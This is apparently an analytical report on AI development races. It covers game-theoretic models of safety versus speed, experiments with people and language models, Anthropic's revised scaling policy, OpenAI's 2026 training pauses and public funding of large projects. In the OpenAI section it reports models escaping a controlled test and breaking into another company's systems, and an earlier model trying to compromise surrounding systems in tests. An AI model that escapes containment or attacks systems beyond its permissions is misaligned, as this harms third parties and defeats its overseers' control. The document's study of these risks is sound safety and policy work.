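| Both accelerate | 5.0 | 3.0 |

At the lower cost, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. At the higher cost, it becomes a coordination game, in which neither country wants to accelerate first but each will if it expects the other to. Trust and verification can solve the coordination game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where even a country that trusts its rival completely gains by accelerating.

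This result depends heavily on the assumption that both countries lose *c* even if the careful one finishes first. If they lost *c* only when an accelerating country won, holding back against a reckless rival would sometimes prevent the disaster, and in this example it would be the better choice once *c* exceeded about 5.3.

Repetition usually makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other later. It fails if both know which round is the last, since neither has a reason to hold back in that round, and so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on to the beginning. AGI adds a complication, because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI stays undeveloped in any round with probability *p*, and that both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint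 is stable when

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

where *C* is a country's income per round when both hold back and *F* is its income when it accelerates alone. With *c* at 1, the square bracket is 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint has to earn only about 0.07 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 0.6 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer.

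It is also unclear why a careful country would earn more than one that accelerates alone. Restraint doesn't require this if the countries can threaten each other. If both promise to accelerate forever after the first breach, and AGI is distant enough, mutual restraint only has to earn each country more than mutual acceleration would. But each country has to be able to detect a breach.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow anyone down

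Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that competitors already racing to deploy AGI would not slow down just because the possible disaster was severe. In the model, the first to deploy pays an investment cost, *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share, *S*. Otherwise each player loses *D*. Since the follower suffers the same disaster as the leader, *D* cancels out when a player compares deploying first with coming second.

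Suppose the follower gets nothing, *I* is 1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 10. A player prefers to deploy first once AGI is worth 1.25, but the expected gain covers the expected losses only once AGI is worth 3.75. Between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy at an expected loss. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until AGI was worth 6.25. A larger *D* raises the 3.75 and 6.25 thresholds but doesn't change the 1.25 threshold.

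The size of the disaster cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with having a rival deploy an equally unsafe system now. It would matter again if waiting gave both players time for more safety research. Tan's result is close to the RAND result for a country whose rival is already accelerating, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to and differ in what they expect the rival to do.

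A player who thinks its rival is less careful has an even stronger reason to hurry, because deploying first also prevents the rival's more dangerous deployment. If the rival's chance of safe deployment were 0.7 in the same example, the player would deploy even an AGI worth nothing, and it would deploy sooner the more it feared disaster.

### When self-interest leads to a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled two states competing for artificial superintelligence to find the point at which fear of catastrophe does restrain a state. A state that races gains speed, but its win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a win by a state that pauses carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for each state, where *C* can be greater than 1.

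Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the smaller of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in the RAND coordination game. Above 8.9, both pause regardless of what they expect the other to do. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

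A lead can make the outcome worse here. With a capability gap of 0.2 and *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the follower races recklessly and wins 38% of the time. This does not happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the leader always knows exactly how much safety it can keep and still win, which a real leader cannot know for certain.

The paper calls the pause a moratorium, but in its equations one state still safely wins superintelligence when both pause. This is closer to careful development than to a halt. A real moratorium would postpone superintelligence, perhaps indefinitely, so states would find it less attractive than they do in the model.

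The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Lowering it to 5% raises the first threshold from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, citing open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they do not show what a government would give up to reduce the risk. (Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.)

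*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that firms can restrain each other without any agreement. In its model, two firms constantly adjust their speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. When the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, and there is no final prize.

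Of the two patterns studied, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and have reached the threshold advance no faster than the threshold does, and a leader that is too far beyond it eventually stops and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing.

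Firms may also agree that racing is better. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 4% a year if they race together and by 2% if they keep to the threshold, and the risk beyond the threshold is constant. The formulas imply that both firms prefer to race together whenever the yearly risk of disaster is below 2%. Coordination would not help, since neither firm wants to slow down. Most people would consider a yearly risk of nearly 2% intolerable, but the firms count only their own profits.

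Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Firms that can keep responding to each other can also use information to enforce restraint. Tan expects verification to calm a race while deployment is far off, but warns that a follower who sees the leader nearing the finish may rush out an unsafe system.

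### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Companies would have reason to move quickly even without rivals, because income is worth more the sooner it arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this motive from two effects of competition. Gan considers three laboratories that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers during a "takeoff period". This period runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

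Each laboratory asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative risk before it would accept that month. Gan calls the answer its hurdle:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π here is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's values, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it, another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its research adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that served all three laboratories, the hurdle would be only 0.25% a month.

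| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
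| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Racing is riskier than the common rule because laboratories compete and because they don't count all the danger from their own research. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which of these effects is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the extra risk, but removing it when laboratories already count all the danger from their research eliminates only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%.

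These sizes are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. The contest's large share of the hurdle follows mostly from that setting of κ. Gan does show that impatience and uncounted danger are too weak to produce such a fast race by themselves. The near-standstill under the common rule is also somewhat doubtful, because the calculation ignores both what customers would gain from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

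In most of Gan's cases, laboratories race harder when there are more of them. Each added laboratory has its own compute, and the table holds the total danger at a given research share fixed. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated. A 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan summarises, holds the industry's total resources fixed and finds that splitting them among more firms shifts resources towards speed. A government that wanted to break up a large AI company to increase competition would have to weigh both results, which point the same way.

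Gan also tested a requirement that every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, though the laboratories undo part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%. For a similar reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, since it covers audits and not speed. More surprisingly, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

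### Sharing the prize

A more direct way to weaken the contest is to make losing less costly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which AI developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to Armstrong's model. The winner gives away a share, τ, of the prize, and the companies' dislike of the causes that receive it is *d*, on the same scale as enmity. The companies then behave as if their enmity had shrunk:

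effective enmity = *e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*)

In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety was 0.2. If the winner donates half the prize to causes that every company values as much as its own profits (*d* = 0), effective enmity falls to 0.5 and safety doubles to 0.4. If the companies value the causes only half as much, safety rises to 0.3. Complete safety would take a pledge of 80% in the first case and about 89% in the second. If the companies find the donations as bad as a disaster, the clause changes nothing, so the choice of recipients matters a great deal.

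A company that alone signed a contract to give up part of its prize would get little in return. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. They find that all the companies can then benefit, because a safer race makes it more likely that there will be a prize to divide. The benefit is largest when the race is most dangerous. They also find that companies seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

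That is reassuring about the period before someone wins, but the harder problem comes afterwards, when a company with a large enough lead might be able to ignore the courts. Its rivals would have to consider this when deciding how much safety to give up. The clause works best if the prize is large, but not so large that the winner can ignore the law.

Sharing also removes the range in which Tan's players deploy at an expected loss. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value would raise the point of deployment from 1.25 to 6.25, the planner's choice. The required share approaches one half as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan's alternative is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. The liability would have to equal twice each player's loss to produce the planner's choice, and nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit,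 forfeited if a company deploys without independent safety certification, would delay deployment somewhat.

### What a change of owner would change

The actors in these models are teams, firms or countries, each with a single set of interests. None of the models includes owners, so the effects of ownership below are inferences from the models' terms, except where a source is named.

Common ownership might lower enmity. If one investor held equal stakes in all three of Gan's laboratories and controlled them, it would gain the same amount whichever laboratory won. It would also bear the danger to all three stakes, so its best pace would be that of the common rule. In a weaker version, the owners who control a team recover half of what it loses when a rival wins. Enmity then falls by half, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1 can double its safety to 0.4.

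This requires control rights as well as a claim on profits, so a fund with non-voting shares in several laboratories could not achieve it. The executives might also keep competing fiercely if their pay and reputation depended on one company.

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they took losses to society into account. A government answerable to its citizens has more reason than a company to do this, although it may still ignore harm abroad. But concern for the public does not guarantee restraint. In Tan's model, a state that dreads a catastrophe still deploys if it expects its rival to deploy anyway, and it deploys sooner if it thinks the rival is careless. Public concern slows a race most reliably when restraint by one side also slows the other.

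State ownership might also raise enmity, because a government may believe that losing the race would end its country's independence, while a company that loses a market can sell something else. However, merging several companies into one national project reduces the number of teams. This tradeoff can be roughly estimated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. With full information and μ at 2, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster, and two states with an enmity of 1 have a 42% chance. If the companies' enmity was only 0.25, their risk would be 27%, and replacing them with the two states would raise it to 42%.

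The merger might also help because a national project that pooled several companies' chips could have a longer lead over its foreign rival. Rivalry between states also persists under private ownership. Abraham and colleagues point out that companies, researchers and governments are already in several overlapping races, so the enmity among private developers may include some of the hostility between their countries.

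The owner's patience also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patient firms pace themselves more easily, and a state laboratory has no investors waiting for a return. But elections shorten a government's horizon, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, so a founder with a controlling stake might be more patient than a president with two years left in office.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

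Most of the models assume a single prize that goes mainly to the winner, which would shrink if rivals could copy the winner quickly. Abraham and colleagues add that the follower might even do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. Firms can still race without a single prize, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is low.

The length of a race also affects how safely developers act. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Each step brings a small income, and the last brings a large prize. Reckless developers take over when the end is near, unless the risk of a setback is high. In a longer race, the income along the way matters more, and careful developers mostly prevail.

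Han and colleagues consider a short race in which skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. They find that developers as a group do better with precautions once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but adopt them on their own only above 78%. Regulation helps the group between 33% and 78%, and makes it worse off below 33%. The 33% threshold is not a guide to public policy, because it leaves out the effects on everyone except the developers.

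The models also assume that every precaution slows development. A month of testing before release does, but other precautions may save time, since an unreliable system is hard to sell and a serious accident could cause a public backlash that delays its developer. Every competitor will take the precautions that don't slow it down, so the race will affect only the rest. Slowing down also doesn't always make development safer. In Gan's model, a longer takeoff helps because researchers use the extra months to learn about safety. If they learned nothing, each month of delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems.

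Finally, most of the models assume that everyone knows the risk and agrees on it. Gan uses both 25% and 75%, Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a state that races and wins, and no experience exists that could show which figure is right. Disagreement among the competitors may be more dangerous than shared ignorance. Suppose that one country in the RAND example puts the cost of catastrophe at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but once it expects the first to accelerate, its best response is to accelerate too. Both countries therefore accelerate, even if the less worried one is wrong about the risk.

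## What competition has done to testing, release and pauses

There is some indirect evidence on whether real competitors behave as the race models predict. Researchers have run small artificial races with people and with language models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly explained when they would stop development or why they stopped it.

### People in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them off as rival companies. After dropouts and failed comprehension tests, 338 people and 2,888 decisions remained in the main analysis. The game works as follows:

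1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Each choice also earns points immediately. A Safe player earns 1 point if the rival is Safe and 0.6 if the rival is Unsafe. An Unsafe player earns 2.4 or 2.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
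4. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who are level split the prize.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk.

The groups differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

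These rules reward some Unsafe choices even at the highest risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback, so their expected earnings are about 99 points. Frequent Unsafe choices in this game are therefore poor evidence that people are careless.

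Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict what they did. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions agree on this one.)

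The lack of any difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% conflicts with the main version of an evolutionary model of the same game, in which players copy whichever strategies earn more (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). That version predicts that Unsafe choices fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. The version that best fits the human data assumes that players respond only weakly to earnings. Real competitors may therefore not have the sharp thresholds found in many race models, where players switch from racing to restraint when the danger rises slightly.

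The paper's positive findings come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results. The strongest is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. But this link is weaker, and just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057), in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline.

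The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out players' first-round choices, the reduction is 21% and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

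The payoffs could also produce this effect even if players don't fear falling behind. Only winners can suffer a setback in the game, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without risk and earn more in every round. A company that expects to lose a real race could still be harmed if its own AI or a rival's causes a catastrophe.

This is the experiment's main limitation as a test of the race models, in which a disaster usually harms everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that governments should reduce competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but their data support only the narrower claim that people tend to do what their rival has just done. Such copying can spread caution as well as recklessness.

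### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player game. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

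The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, falls between the other two Gemini models.

The averages don't show how differently the players reacted. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the stated risk. People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did, for most models.

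In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, consistent with the falling-behind account. But when one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven models may do better, but we cannot tell from their moves alone whether they were weighing the risks or reacting to the wording.

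The experiment is therefore weak evidence about companies. But it does count against the idea that the incentives of a race determine how competitors behave, since eight kinds of player faced the same incentives and behaved very differently. Who makes decisions inside a company may matter a good deal, even when competition is fierce.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability with safeguards and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

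On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general commitment to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but its commitment to secure the weights of more capable models against theft by states became a recommendation.

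Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors and involve "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in strategically important fields.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
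| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No specific commitment |

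The first row closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. The race models predict the least care in the situation described in the last row, where Anthropic has also promised the least. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to make clear that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and described the change as mostly a clarification.

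Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The new policy is therefore good evidence of how the company expects competition to work, but not that a rival has forced it to skip a precaution.

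Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: the tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not build some of the safeguards alone. RAND, for example, describes its own strictest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

The first of these reasons shows how new releases can outpace testing. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial of whether the models would actually help someone do dangerous work. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that developers, including Anthropic, have released more powerful models by the time the results are in.

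Earlier changes to the policy are harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the standard interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its third tier of safeguards, it narrowed that tier's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that they hardly affected the risks in question. The dates are consistent with Anthropic having loosened both rules to release models faster, but also with the reasons it gave.

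Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

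They first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy, because a pause would have been a convincing signal of danger and a published risk report is a much weaker one. They later came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would probably break. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy.

Others had taken the commitment more seriously. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The written rules changed less than it first appears, but much of the promise's value depended on people believing it. Rivals may now find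 Anthropic's remaining conditional promises less persuasive, and those promises only calm a race if rivals believe them.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills under its own safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both developments as the reasons for slowing down. Together, that paper and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describe what stopped in fair detail.

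| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited form of code execution returned fairly quickly; staff reviewed the other work case by case |
| Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
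| Astra training and tests that did not meet new security rules | A significant number were still on hold on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI put only its largest training runs on hold and continued smaller runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even so, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

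OpenAI wrote that the restraint brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to accept these burdens voluntarily.

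OpenAI may not have slowed down to prevent a catastrophe. A company whose models have just broken into another firm has to repair its own systems and consider lawsuits, customers and regulators, whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers of AI. All these motives would have produced much the same announcement. The pauses are easiest to explain as a response to a danger that had already harmed someone and that people would blame on OpenAI. The promise Anthropic withdrew concerned a more distant danger, for which several companies would share responsibility. If companies generally react this way, competition will weaken precautions against shared catastrophes more than precautions against embarrassing accidents.

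The reason for the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring is similarly unclear. Before July, the company concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Possible reasons include haste, the cost of computing power, and an honest misjudgement about which runs were dangerous.

It is also hard to tell how much the extra weeks improved safety. In tests modelled on the July incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to compromise surrounding systems 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself and credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so much of the improvement might have happened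 without a pause.

### Whether restraint spreads

If companies behave like the people in the experiment, one company's caution should encourage caution in others. Anthropic hoped for this when it published its first policy, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But adopting a framework is much easier than pausing. Williams and Freund worry that less caution could spread too, if other companies use the new version of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reporting rules.

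OpenAI did not ask rivals to stop in its announcements, or make its decision to resume depend on what they did. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, restrain each other by watching and responding. One company can pause briefly without such an arrangement, but a long pause is harder. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

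OpenAI's two-week pause is only a weak counterexample to this. Even the mildest common rule that Gan considers lengthens the dangerous period of development by twelve months, and a company willing to lose two weeks to a rival may well be unwilling to lose a year.

The American government seemed unlikely to help when Anthropic changed its policy. The company complained that the government was putting competitiveness and economic growth first and that safety had yet to gain much traction there. Williams and Freund reply that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for regulation, though they accept that the political climate makes this difficult.

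The government's role in the Astra delay seems to have been small. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. OpenAI wrote the new security requirements, decided when it had met them, and restarted its largest training run.

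## How public and private money affect the speed of development

OpenAI did not need permission to pause or restart its training runs, and companies have similar control over the pace of their spending. Governments have much less freedom over how fast they spend unless they are frightened.

### What starts and stops the money

A company can raise its budget as soon as its executives expect enough revenue to justify it. In January 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. By October they had added at least about $80 billion. The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* puts all US federal research spending, including weapons and medicine, at about $200 billion a year.

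Alphabet and Meta found some of the cash by stopping share buybacks, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle also borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in those months.

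Investors can lose confidence just as quickly. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four companies' combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion after they published their results for the third quarter of 2026. A fall like that makes selling new shares more expensive and gives shareholders a reason to demand cuts, although it takes no cash from the company. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. At Microsoft, at least, the shortage of finished data centres seems to be a tighter limit than investor sentiment.

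A public agency usually has to wait for the legislature to appropriate money, often one year at a time, and then follow purchasing rules meant to prevent waste and favouritism. But it can fund work that may never earn anything. Fear of a rival can remove most of the delays. Congress decided to fund the Apollo moon programme only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a human into space (Stine, 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Congressional Research Service).

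Funding that depends on fear also goes away when the fear does. Stine compares the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. In all three, funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project and hired companies such as DuPont to build and operate its factories. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb fuel would work, so the Army paid for uranium enrichment in Tennessee and plutonium production in Washington State at the same time. It tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945.

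The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Such an overrun would normally bring hearings and probably a halt. But the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the work. Part of the project's speed therefore came from a lack of oversight. A government could not easily repeat that for data centres that use as much electricity as a city.

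The Army also had a clear goal and was its own customer. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large fuel projects that industry considered too risky. The corporation had neither advantage, and its fuel had to compete with oil. Congress closed it after oil prices fell, the Reagan administration withdrew support and the corporation ran into environmental and administrative problems. A state AI programme to build a particular weapon would resemble the bomb project in this respect, while one that had to find paying users would be closer to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

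In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, equates that share to about $122 billion. If nominal GDP has grown by around 5% since then, the figure for 2026 is about $128 billion. The four companies together plan to spend nearly six times that amount this year, and each of them, even Meta, plans to spend more than $128 billion.

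The companies' spending is worldwide and not all of it is for AI, but less than a fifth would have to go on AI in the United States to match the Manhattan Project's peak. The money is also spent on fairly similar things, since most of the wartime money went on industrial plants too. The main difference is that four rival companies are spending the modern sum on many products, while the Army spent everything on one.

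### How large a consolidated project could be

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training, by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI computing power and spend a share of GDP comparable to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The run would be about 500 times the size of the largest known at the time, and 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4. On existing trends, developers would reach that scale about two years later.

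They made the calculation in two ways. The first starts from the budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
2. At first, each dollar of hardware provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and this improves by 30% a year.
3. The training run lasts 100 days, and the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed.
4. Less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

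The first calculation gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project takes over most of the AI chips in the country. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the share Berg and Ho give for all of NASA at the height of Apollo. Stine puts the moon programme alone at 0.4%. A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project itself would therefore buy only half as much compute, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the first method.

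Electricity is the most obvious obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could get this much power, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put its own orders first. They leave out the disruption to chip supplies that a war over Taiwan would cause, and the rise in chip prices from so much extra demand.

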